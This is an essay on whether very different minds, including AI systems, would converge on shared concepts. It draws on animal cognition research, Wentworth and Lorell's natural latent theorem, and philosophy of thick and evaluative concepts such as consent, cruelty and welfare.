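Some invertebrates also respond to animal features, though these responses vary with the species' way of life. Blue crabs stay motionless for longer when artificial eyes face them. Honeybees can tell faces from other patterns, but only after training. One species of paper wasp, whose members recognise each other by their varied facial markings, seems to have a specialised ability to learn faces, which a closely related species without distinctive faces lacks. These wasps resemble some vertebrates in this respect more than they resemble their close relatives, which suggests that an animal's needs can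 matter more than its ancestry.

### Inherited or evolved independently

Animals' sense of number supports convergence only if it evolved separately in several lineages, because each lineage is then a new case of a brain arriving at number. If chicks, monkeys and babies all inherited it from one ancient fish, evolution produced it only once, and testing more of that fish's descendants does not add another case. Its survival in so many lineages would show that it was useful to animals built like them, but not that a different kind of mind would arrive at it.

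Nieder argues that number sense evolved separately in bony fish, birds and mammals. Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor about 320 million years ago. In crows and monkeys, number neurons are in areas that develop from different parts of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, and these areas contain different classes of nerve cell. Nieder also notes that amphibians and reptiles mostly seem to rely on continuous quantity. In one study, tortoises chose four slices of tomato over one 69% of the time but did little better than chance in other comparisons, such as two against four. If the common ancestor of land vertebrates had a number sense, amphibians and reptiles should probably do better than this.

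Researchers disagree about whether number sense has a common origin. Lorenzi, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2025), in *Is there an innate sense of number in the brain?*, think one is likely, at least across vertebrates, and report that newborn chicks and zebrafish already have neurons that respond to number. This doesn't settle the question, because each lineage could have evolved its own innate number sense. But the reptile evidence against a common origin is also weak. It comes from a few studies in which untrained animals chose food, and Nieder himself regards success in such tests as only suggestive. Failure shouldn't count for much more, since a tortoise may pick the smaller pile because it isn't hungry.

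Even if Nieder is right, the vertebrate cases are not fully independent. Fish, birds and mammals all seem to use the pallium for number, and its wiring is similar in birds and mammals. They inherited similar brain structures and may have developed them in similar ways for that reason. Insects would be a much better test of convergence. Their ancestors separated from ours about 600 million years ago, and the last common ancestor probably had no brain at all. If honeybees really represent number, they are the strongest case for convergence in this literature, though the evidence comes mainly from trained animals and none of it is neural.

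The case is weaker still for objects and animacy, because most of the experiments compare vertebrates with other vertebrates. Lorenzi and Vallortigara leave open whether different species inherited the preference for faces from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. They note that if it goes back to an early vertebrate, reptiles should have it too, and young tortoises do seem to distinguish face-like patterns.

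Experiments with inexperienced chicks were designed to answer a separate question, whether a concept is innate. A finding that it is innate may be less useful than it first appears for predicting what an AI system will learn. If chicks hatch expecting hidden objects to persist, the expectation came from natural selection, so each chick is not a new example of a mind discovering this, as it would be if it had learned it from its own experience.

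### Whether core knowledge is one kind of thing

In *Is core knowledge a natural subdivision of infant cognition?*, Kaicher, Conti and colleagues (2024) doubt that Spelke's set of core knowledge systems has a real boundary. They describe three other abilities that appear early, work automatically and occur in other species: sorting continuous sensations into categories, connecting words or gestures with things, and detecting abstract patterns. One-month-old babies hear certain speech sounds as belonging to separate categories, and macaques hear the boundary in the same place. The number system also interacts with the rest of the mind, although one might expect a core system to be isolated from it. Among the Tsimane', a people in Bolivia, adults who have learned to count rely more on number, relative to area, than adults who haven't.

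This criticism makes it harder to generalise from the animal findings, though it does not cast doubt on them and even adds to the list of abilities that species share. If core knowledge were a natural kind, like a chemical element, evidence about object and number would be some evidence about any other concept of that kind. If it is only a convenient label, anyone who thinks that fairness is shared in the same way has to show this by studying fairness.

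### A checklist for other concepts

The research on number suggests five tests for any claim that minds have converged on a concept:

- **Untrained subjects.** The animal should respond without training on the concept, because a long course of rewards can teach a rule that the animal would never have formed by itself.
- **Distant lineages.** The concept should occur in species whose common ancestor probably lacked it. Otherwise many species may amount to one case.
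- **Shared signature limits.** The species should fail in the same distinctive ways, and the failures should persist when the animals are rested and motivated.
- **Neural evidence.** Something in the brain should respond to the property itself, across different displays, and ideally should predict the animal's mistakes.
- **Controls for simpler cues.** The response should survive when experimenters remove each cheaper explanation, as they did with area and outline.

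Number comes closest to passing all five tests, but its best evidence comes from different animals on different tests. The neural evidence is from crows and monkeys, and the evidence from a distant lineage is from honeybees. The experiments on hidden objects are well controlled and use very inexperienced chicks, but chicks are vertebrates like us and the evidence is behavioural. It would therefore be unreasonable to dismiss a value-laden concept for failing one test. But a concept that failed most of them would have much weaker support than object or number, even if many animals behaved as though they had it.

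## When two minds must share a concept: the natural latent conditions

Experiments on animals can show that some minds share a concept, but not that every mind making the same predictions must share it. Wentworth and Lorell proved a result of this stronger kind. It gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that another has an equivalent concept, without looking inside the other's model.

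Two models can make the same predictions and still work in completely different ways, a difficulty the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. One sailor may predict the tides from the position of the moon, and another from patterns in old harbour records. If their predictions always match, nobody can tell from the predictions whether the second sailor has anything like the first one's concept of the moon's pull.

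### Two agents and two observations

The result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with a latent variable Λ_B, and the two variables may be very different.

Alice and Bob must meet two requirements. One is agreement on observables, which means that they give every combination of observations the same probability:

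P_A(x₁, x₂) = P_B(x₁, x₂) for all x₁ and x₂

They can disagree about everything else in the world, but they do have to agree on what the two observations are. The other requirement is mediation. Each agent's latent variable must explain everything that connects the observations, so that they are independent of each other once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Rolls of a loaded die are an example. Someone who doesn't know how the die is loaded can learn from the first 500 rolls what to expect from the next 500. Someone who already knows the loading learns nothing more about the next 500 from the first 500, so the loading mediates between the two batches.

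Alice can only be sure of a translation if her variable meets a further condition, redundancy. This means that either observation is enough to work out the variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of the bicycle is redundant if any patch of the photograph shows it. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. A variable that listed every detail of the photograph would mediate, because someone who knew it would learn nothing more about one patch by looking at the other. A variable that always had the same value would be redundant, because its value could be known from any patch. A variable that meets both conditions has to contain everything the observations have in common and nothing else.

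For example, suppose a pack of cards has some cards missing, and someone looks through it before and after a thorough shuffle. Either look is enough to find out which cards are missing. Once they know which cards are missing, the order before the shuffle gives no information about the order afterwards. The set of missing cards is therefore a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect to find natural latents wherever part of a system's state lasts while the rest gets scrambled.

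Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. The heights of two brothers are correlated, but there is no quantity that someone could work out exactly from either one. Exact natural latents exist only when the observations are independent apart from some fixed constraint, such as the rule that shuffling doesn't add or remove cards.

### Why the conditions guarantee a translation

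The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Λ mediates between the observations X₁ and X₂, and that Λ′ is redundant. Anyone who sees either one alone can work out Λ′, so the observations share at least the information in Λ′. But because Λ mediates, they share no information except through Λ. So anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

This guarantees that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, and therefore redundant, any mediating variable Bob uses determines it. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, and the agents have the same concept under different names.

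Wentworth and Lorell also proved that the conditions are necessary. Bob may use any mediator, even the first observation, X₁. X₁ counts as a mediator because someone who already knows it can't learn anything more about X₂ from it. To guarantee a translation in this case, Alice needs a variable that she could work out from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so she must be able to work out her variable from X₂ alone too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

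This part of the proof assumes that Alice wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob. If her concept fails the conditions, some possible agent lacks it, but the actual Bob may still have it, perhaps because he has a similar brain or because she taught him. So passing the conditions is strong evidence that others have an equivalent concept, but failing them is only weak evidence that others lack one.

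Real observations rarely determine a variable exactly, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty (the entropy) that remains about A after someone learns B. The theorem then becomes:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The term ε_red is the most uncertainty that either observation alone leaves about Λ′. The term ε_med is how much information the observations still carry about each other given Λ. If both terms are small, the mediator Λ nearly determines the redundant variable Λ′.

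Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches of flips. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same majority unless the coin is very close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority side.

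### Recognising an object and recognising consent

The following numbers are invented to illustrate why an object's identity could meet these conditions more easily than consent could.

Suppose that something is either a cup or a bowl, with even odds, and that a glance from either side identifies it with a 1% chance of error. For a yes-or-no question with even odds and an error rate p, the remaining uncertainty is:

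h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, this is about 0.08 bits per view. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, then by the theorem it leaves at most 2 × 0.08, or 0.16, bits of uncertainty about the object. Someone who could read Bob's variable and translate it perfectly would then confuse cups and bowls at most about 8% of the time. This holds even if Bob has never thought in terms of cups and bowls.

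Now suppose a patient either consented to an operation or did not, again with even odds. The first observation is whether the patient walks into the operating theatre, and the second is whether the patient lies still for the anaesthetist. Each matches the patient's consent 80% of the time. With p = 0.2, each observation leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The theorem's limit is now 1.44 bits, which guarantees nothing because the original uncertainty was only 1 bit.

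If Bob's only variable is whether the patient walked in, he meets both requirements and still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about consent, so the limit is not merely too cautious here. Even using both observations, with independent errors, would leave 0.54 bits.

Fear makes things worse because it can connect the observations in a way that consent doesn't explain. Suppose that 20% of the patients who didn't consent are frightened and comply both times, while the other 80% refuse both times, and that patients who did consent still fail to comply 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons on each occasion. Each observation is still wrong 20% of the time, but among patients who didn't consent, the first now predicts the second perfectly. On average, the observations carry 0.36 bits of information about each other even when we know whether the patient consented. Consent therefore no longer mediates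 between them, and a model that explains the observations must also include fear.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all patients who consent or are frightened comply both times, and all others refuse both times. Then whether a patient will comply is an exact natural latent, and consent meets neither condition. Any agent that explained these observations would have a concept equivalent to compliance, but it might be unable to distinguish the consenting patients from the frightened ones.

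### The choice of observations

Consent looks hard to recognise in the example partly because the evidence is poor. Better evidence would be what the patient told a friend the evening before and what the patient remembers a year later. If each is wrong only 3% of the time, and the errors are independent, each leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient consented. The table compares the cases, with an exact mediator in each.

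| Variable | Observations | Error rate of each | Uncertainty after one observation | Most that the theorem allows after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup or bowl | Two views | 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Consent | Two acts of compliance | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits (no guarantee) |
| Consent | A private conversation and a later memory | 3% | 0.19 bits | 0.39 bits |

Legal records can also help, but a patient who lies still out of fear may have signed the consent form for the same reason, so the signature and the compliance could both be misleading. The error rates in the table also depend on there being a settled fact about whether the patient consented, and philosophers dispute what consent is.

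Objects depend on the choice of observations as well. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that nobody can tell from the state of a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Larger pieces of the animal usually reveal the species, and so do the small pieces that contain its DNA. Similarly, one roll of the loaded die reveals very little about the loading, but 500 rolls reveal a lot. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

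The natural latent conditions don't depend on the coordinates used to describe an observation, because re-describing it without losing information doesn't change how much uncertainty it leaves. This is an advantage over defining a concept as a cluster of similar things, since two colours may be close together in one coordinate system and far apart in another. But the conditions do depend on which parts of the world count as X₁ and X₂.

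This dependence affects consent much more than objects. Any animal with eyes can get two views of a cup, but private conversations and legal records exist only among creatures that talk and write. An AI system trained on human writing has plenty of this evidence, so the theorem could help explain why it learned a good equivalent of the human concept of consent. That explanation wouldn't apply to a mind without access to human language.

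### Does temperature depend on the observer?

An objection from 2026 is that even temperature, the standard example of a natural abstraction, depends on an observer's choices. Ludwig Boltzmann defined the entropy of a gas by counting the detailed arrangements of molecules that look the same on a large scale. But positions and velocities vary continuously, so there is nothing to count until someone divides the possibilities into cells, which is called coarse-graining. The laws of motion don't specify how to do this, and observers with different instruments or interests could do it differently. According to the objection, they could then arrive at different large-scale variables, so physics alone doesn't make temperature the natural summary of a gas. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* had already raised similar doubts about abstractions in general.

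The objection is stronger against entropy than against temperature. For a given quantity of gas, making the cells smaller adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy. Temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy, so the size of the cells doesn't affect it.

However, the scale of the observations matters. Wentworth and Lorell treat temperature as a natural latent between pieces of gas that each contain a huge number of molecules. The speed of a single molecule is only weak evidence of the temperature, so an observer that only dealt with single molecules might have no use for the concept.

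So the theorem implies that temperature is natural for observers that deal with gases in bulk, but not that it is natural for every possible observer. In practice this limit hardly matters for temperature, because all animals and nearly all human instruments deal with gases in bulk. It matters more for a concept like consent, where far fewer observers can make the useful observations.

### From a possible translation to a concept in use

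The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is easy to find. A camera's pixel-by-pixel record of one view of the cup is a mediator between the two views. That record nearly determines whether the object is a cup, but the camera has no concept of a cup in any ordinary sense. All the recognition would have to happen in the translation from pixels to concept.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons a mind might go further than the camera and represent the natural latent separately. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited capacity that must predict one observation from the other will tend to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so a system that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs will tend to rely on it. These are reasonable expectations about well-designed systems,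 but Wentworth and Lorell did not prove them.

An agent's goals may also affect which information it keeps. *Natural Abstraction*, an essay on a simple mathematical version of this problem, examines when agents with different goals would keep the same information if each could pass only some of it through a bottleneck. The natural latent conditions alone can't answer this, because they don't mention goals. For example, an agent that only had to schedule operating theatres might discard a patient's consent even if it were easy to infer from the evidence.

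The theorem gives even less information about whether an agent will care about a concept it shares with us. Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) connects the result to the pointers problem, the difficulty of finding what in another mind's model corresponds to the variables that human values depend on. A natural latent could solve part of that problem by guaranteeing that the AI's model contains an equivalent of the human variable. But an AI with an equivalent of our concept of consent could know exactly which patients had consented and still operate on the others.

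### Natural or merely convergent

Wentworth and Lorell's result explains shared concepts by the structure of the world. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposed a less ambitious explanation in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026). He compared concepts to the bodies of sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins, which evolved nearly the same shape because they had to swim fast. But that shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and they look very different.

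Kulveit thinks concepts converge in a similar way. Learners with similar data, tasks and pressures form similar concepts, but the agreement may break down if their architecture or training changes. It may also be partial in ways ordinary cases don't reveal, as when an image classifier labels normal photographs as people do but labels slightly altered ones differently.

He accepts that natural latents are one important source of convergence, but argues that observed agreement is usually weak evidence for them. Similar minds might share a concept because the world's structure forces all minds to share it, or just because they are similar. The findings on number in crows and monkeys have this weakness, while those in honeybees have much less of it.

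Kulveit thinks which concepts aliens would share with us depends on their circumstances. He expects any aliens in our universe to discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they also live at a similar physical scale and act in similar surroundings, he expects them to have categories like containers, tools and agents. He expects them to have concepts like money and promises only if they have studied Earth or learned from human data. Consent isn't on his list, but it seems closest to promises, since both involve one person changing what another is permitted or obliged to do.

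Readers of the essay questioned whether the two hypotheses are different. They argued that wings evolved several times because the laws of physics allow only certain ways of flying, so the convergence and the physical laws are parts of the same phenomenon. Another commenter replied that the pressures that matter are close to universal, because any capable mind needs to predict well and use time and memory efficiently, so even minds with very different senses should share many concepts. The commenter added that if convergence required further shared pressures, the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting.

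This reply works well for objects, because any predictor saves an enormous amount of memory by tracking whole objects instead of atoms. It works less well for value-laden concepts like consent, which improve predictions only for minds that have to deal with people.

The disagreement has practical consequences for the concept of good. *Dialogue* (2026), an exchange between the AI safety researchers Gabriel Alfour and davidad (David Dalrymple), opens with the thesis that recent language models have grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good, rather than merely copying human values. If this is true, people could have more confidence in AI systems that act on their own understanding of good. Kulveit worries that such a model's concept may agree with the human one in most cases only because of how the model was trained. A system that optimised hard for its own concept could then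 find the cases where the two differ. He says he doesn't know which of these is true. The commenter who defended universal pressures guessed that different kinds of agents wouldn't reliably share the human concept of good, though it might be a natural one for any agent that has to predict humans.

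## What makes a concept value-laden

The concepts of fairness and consent look harder for a very different mind to share than the concept of an object. People give several reasons: nobody can see or touch fairness, societies invented it, and calling a division fair means taking a view about what someone is owed. These reasons concern abstractness, social construction and evaluation, which often occur together but affect convergence in different ways.

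### Abstract, constructed or evaluative

A concept is abstract if its instances don't look, sound or feel alike. Number is abstract, since three pebbles don't look or sound like three knocks at a door. Yet number has better evidence of convergence than object or animacy, so abstractness alone doesn't stop minds from sharing a concept.

A concept is socially constructed if its instances depend on collective agreement. The philosopher John Searle argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that money and citizenship exist only because enough people agree that they do. A mind that had never met a society with money might have no use for the concept, but one that watched people shop could identify money by seeing which pieces of paper shopkeepers accepted. It wouldn't have to want money or approve of it, just as a monk who has given up his possessions can agree with a banker about which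 notes are genuine.

Evaluation is a separate difficulty. The monk and the banker might watch someone sell bread during a famine and disagree about whether the seller exploited the buyers, even though both saw everything a camera could have recorded and agree about every price and payment.

| Concept | Abstract | Socially constructed | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | No | No | No |
| Number | Yes | No | No |
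| Money | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cruelty | Yes | No, on most views | Yes |
| Rudeness | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The concepts of a pebble and of rudeness differ in all three features, so if minds shared one more widely than the other, comparing them wouldn't show which feature caused the difference.

### How far people share concepts

Abstract words don't always vary more in meaning between languages than concrete ones. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages by checking whether a word and its translation had the same neighbours, the words closest to them in meaning. Words for number, quantity and kinship matched best. Words for natural kinds, artefacts and common actions matched much less well, although most of them stand for things people can see. The method may favour number,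 because "five" falls between "four" and "six" in any language. And because the study compared subject areas, this result doesn't show whether evaluative words vary more than descriptive ones.

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured agreement within one language. They asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts in English, in 100 to 150 characters each. A language model turned each definition into a point in a space where similar meanings are close together. A concept's sharedness is one minus the average distance between two people's definitions of it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

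| Domain | Broad concept | Intermediate concept | Specific concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural kinds | Plant, 0.787 | Flower, 0.814 | Rose, 0.846 |
| Artefacts | Clothing, 0.809 | Jacket, 0.847 | Blazer, 0.833 |
| Social concepts | Game, 0.789 | Board game, 0.815 | Chess, 0.822 |

Durstewitz and Buehler found that people agreed about equally on plants and games, with no general advantage for natural kinds. Roses scored higher than chess, but jackets scored as high as roses. One might expect more agreement about plants if nature fixes the boundaries of natural kinds and convention fixes those of social concepts.

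This is weak evidence about value-laden concepts, because none of the nine concepts was evaluative and all three social ones were games. The study also had only one concept for each combination of domain and level, and it did not control separately for abstractness. The scores partly reflect how much there is to say about a concept. Definitions of roses were closer on average to definitions of flowers (0.798 on the same scale) than different people's definitions of plants were to each other. The definitions also captured only part of what people meant. When participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept, their own definitions predicted the choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People repeated their own choices 89% of the time.

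In some earlier studies that Durstewitz and Buehler review, however, people differed more as concepts became more abstract, and social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between people's brain responses. The evidence on abstract and social concepts is therefore mixed, and the new study gives no figure for a word like "fair" or "cruel".

Even high agreement among people would be weak evidence of convergence, because people have the same kind of brain and learn words from one another. Low agreement would be more informative, since minds that differ more than people do would probably agree even less.

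### Thick concepts

Without such measurements, the case that evaluation is a special obstacle depends on philosophical arguments about evaluative words. Many of these words describe as well as evaluate. Calling someone selfish is normally a criticism, but it also implies that they put themselves ahead of others, so someone who betrays one friend to please another may act badly without being selfish. By contrast, calling an act "bad" gives almost no information about what happened.

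In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick" for concepts like selfishness, cruelty and courage. He thought the world guides their use, because whether an act is courageous depends on what the person did and risked. They also guide action, because the fact that an act would be cruel is often a reason not to do it. Thin concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong have much less descriptive content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* cautions that it is hard to define the difference neutrally, since people who believe in objective moral facts think the world guides the use of "wrong" too.

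Williams also thought that thick concepts tend to have a point only within a particular way of life. "Lewd" belongs to one kind of sexual morality, and industriousness may count as a virtue only where people accept something like the Protestant work ethic. Some societies may have no concept of courage. If some humans can do without a concept, it is unlikely that every capable mind would form it. The best candidates for convergence are therefore thick concepts that serve an interest found in every society.

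John McDowell (1981) gave the best-known argument that nobody can learn a concept like "cruel" from its descriptive part alone. He thought that an outsider who could make no sense of a community's moral outlook might memorise which acts its members had called cruel, but wouldn't know whether the word applied to a new act. If "cruel" were just a description plus a negative attitude, the outsider could grasp the description and apply the word correctly to new acts without understanding what people have against cruelty. McDowell concluded that the description and the evaluation can't always be separated.

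The outsider in this argument is an extreme case. An atheist can learn what a congregation will call blasphemous by imagining the believers' view, without starting to disapprove of blasphemy. The argument requires a learner to understand the concept's evaluative point, but not to care about it. It therefore gives no reason to doubt that an indifferent mind could have the concept of cruelty. It suggests only that a mind with no idea why anyone would object to cruelty couldn't form the concept just by studying cruel acts.

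Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a description can be sufficient, since anyone who agrees that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect has to agree that it is rude. If she was right, a mind with no interest in manners could identify rude remarks by looking for that kind of offence. Critics reply that the same reasoning would allow someone to infer that an act is lewd, and so bad in a way, because it is an overt sexual display. Many people accept that description but reject the condemnation. Foot's description also includes the idea of respect, which an outsider might find as hard to understand as rudeness.

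Stephan Burton suggested a compromise in 1992. On his account, "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The description and the evaluation are separate, but the description also fits people who aren't selfish. Someone who helps herself when she could have helped two other people just as much may not be selfish, but she might be if she could have helped seven. An outsider's concept could therefore partially converge with ours if the outsider knew that selfish people put themselves first but not which of the people who do so are selfish.

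### Shapelessness

Some evaluative concepts may be shapeless, meaning that their instances have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives Margaret Little's example of cruelty. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't cruel.

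Context can also reverse a judgment repeatedly. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Simon Kirchin's example of a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it could be kind if the chocolate might rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, though, sharing the chocolate may be kinder. Kirchin thought such variations could continue indefinitely.

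Väyrynen distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. The weaker version is that no such common feature is part of the meaning of "cruel". This would not greatly hinder convergence, since the meaning of "water" doesn't include H₂O either, but chemists still discovered that samples of water share a composition. The stronger version is that cruel acts have no non-evaluative similarity for anyone to discover.

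An invented example shows how the stronger claim would keep a learner from generalizing. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe every act, such as whether anyone bled and whether anyone was laughing. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible kinds of act. If these facts settle whether an act is cruel, a complete list of the cruel kinds exists. But if the list has no pattern, a learner that has seen correct labels for 10,000 kinds has covered less than 1% of them and can only guess about the rest. A learner that understands why people object to cruelty can group the same acts by that objection, and may need only a few examples.

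However, it is far from clear that the stronger claim is true. McDowell mainly argued that nothing rules it out. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature. The strongest conclusion he found explicitly defended was that it may be true for all we know.

Even if the shapelessness thesis is true, a learner could study the people who make the judgments instead of the acts they judge. Human disapproval has causes, and a learner that modelled them well could predict which new acts people would call cruel. It could then describe cruel acts by how humans respond to them. McDowell might reply that nobody can specify the right responses without evaluating, since people can disapprove of the wrong things. But the learner could still match ordinary use fairly closely. Shapelessness is therefore a much greater obstacle to forming a concept alone than to learning it from people, as language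 models do.

### The pattern that learners pick up

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral concepts can't be shapeless. They describe someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life and decides it was right. When she hears that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. At each step, descriptive information changes her mind.

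*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument. People have finite minds and learn a word from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it to new cases. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which learners pick up. This common feature may be complicated. Some games resemble each other because they involve competition, others because they involve skill or luck, and there may be no single feature of this kind that all games have. But all games could still share the more complex feature of having at least one of the features on a suitable list. Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that it would be incredible for people to apply "right" so consistently if the acts it applies to were only a random collection.

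Tsu replies that if the common feature is extremely complex, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people learn it, and that nobody has written it down even for games. Tsu also suggests that people may learn from typical examples, since they identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, or may learn rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly. Neither method requires a feature that every bird shares.

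These last two replies succeed against the claim that all instances share something, but they don't help much against convergence. A set of typical examples with other cases around it is still a pattern that another mind might learn, and so is a rule with exceptions. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that people couldn't learn "cruel" if they had nothing regular to respond to.

It is harder to say whether a different mind would notice the same regularity. Tsu points out that people use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. A chemist who had never seen anyone carve jade would have no reason to put these two in one class and leave out everything else. A carver may group them because they look and polish alike. Both groupings depend on real properties of the stones, but which one seems natural depends on what the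 person wants to do with them.

McDowell thought moral concepts depend on shared interests in a similar way. He held that people can apply a concept to new cases because they share a form of life, including a sense of what is outrageous and which things are alike. Tsu gives the example of a grown man in colourful clothes who dances for his elderly parents. People in China would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might notice what several such performances have in common but not understand why they count as piety.

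The foreigner can ask, and would probably understand the answer, having had parents as well. A mind with no parents and no attachments would have more to learn. The argument from finite learners therefore shows that creatures with human interests can learn human moral concepts. It doesn't show that other minds would form these concepts without help, because they might find the pattern only after someone pointed it out, and then have little use for it.

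Concepts outside ethics also resist definition. Väyrynen argues that nobody can define "horse", "red" or "painful" in independent terms either. Evolutionary fitness is a similar concept in biology, since it depends on thick fur in one environment and on small size in another. Fitness may have no common physical description, but anyone who wants to predict which animals will leave descendants needs something like it. So a concept can resist definition and still be one that many minds would form. Arguments from shapelessness don't prove that cruelty differs from fitness in this respect. A defender of convergence would still have to show that the concept of cruelty is useful to a mind that doesn't already have a stake in how people treat one another.

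### Moral terms as names of natural kinds

Some philosophers think moral words work like the names of species or chemical substances. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, attribute this view to Richard Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton. Boyd's version has the clearest consequences for convergence. Biologists can't define a horse by a list of essential features, because any feature they chose would be missing in some horses. But the typical features of horses tend to occur together because of common descent and interbreeding. Boyd thought "good" names a similar cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support each other, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life.

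Boyd combined this with a causal theory of reference, which holds that a word refers to whatever regulates its use over time. People who talked about water before anyone knew its composition were still referring to H₂O, because that was the substance that caused them to use the word. Similarly, people with mistaken ideas about goodness could still be referring to the cluster, and could learn more about it by investigation.

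Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet like Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. Most philosophers agree that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to that other liquid. If an Earthling said "water is H₂O" and an inhabitant denied it, they would be talking about different liquids, so they wouldn't really disagree.

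For the moral case, suppose that use of the word "right" on Earth is regulated by whether an act maximises happiness, an example from *Moral Twin Earth* (2011). On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to praise acts and decide what to do, but their use of the word is regulated by whether an act respects certain absolute duties. Suppose someone could save five people by killing one. An Earthling calls the killing right, and a Twin Earthling calls it wrong. According to the causal theory, they are talking about different properties and may both be correct. Horgan and Timmons think it is obvious that they disagree. If they do, what regulates the use of "right" doesn't fix its meaning as it does for "water".

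Defenders of Boyd's approach have two standard replies, according to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. They can explain away the intuition that the two speakers disagree, or develop a theory of moral language that allows for the disagreement. Jorn Sonderholm tried to discredit the intuition in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons replied in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The dispute depends heavily on intuitions about an imaginary planet, which are weak evidence about how words get their meanings and even weaker evidence about which concepts other minds would form.

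Still, the two positions have different consequences for convergence. If Boyd is right, an alien biologist who studied humans closely could discover the cluster of human goods just as it could discover horses, but this would be convergence on a fact about humans. An alien species with different needs might have a different cluster, and the causal theory implies that its word for "good" would refer to that cluster. Creatures that never met humans would form our concept only if the same needs supported one another in the same way elsewhere.

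If Horgan and Timmons are correct, two communities can share the concept of rightness because both use it to settle what to do, even though they apply it to different acts. Any creatures that deliberate and criticise one another might then have the concept, so convergence on thin concepts could be common. But this convergence would be of little use for the pointers problem, because an AI system could have our concept of rightness, in this sense, and still call it right to kill one person to save five when its builders think it is wrong.

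## Welfare: being well off and recognising it in others

People everywhere care how well they and those close to them are doing, so welfare is a good candidate for a value-laden concept that very different minds might share. To test this, researchers need to know what the concept refers to, but philosophers disagree about that.

### Three theories of welfare

Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three kinds in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and philosophers still use his classification. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they never learn that they got it. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. Pleasure is usually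 on the list too.

The theories agree about most ordinary cases. A calf with a broken leg is badly off according to all of them, because it is in pain, wants the pain to stop and can't do what healthy calves do. But they disagree about a case that the philosopher Shelly Kagan made well known. A businessman dies contented, believing that his family loved him, his community respected him and his business was thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his neighbours only pretended to respect him because he gave them money, and his partner was stealing from the company. Hedonism implies that his life went as well as it would have if his beliefs had been true, because it felt the same. Desire theories imply that it went much worse, because he wanted to be loved, not merely to believe he was. Objective list theories imply this too, because he lacked love and was ignorant about his own life.

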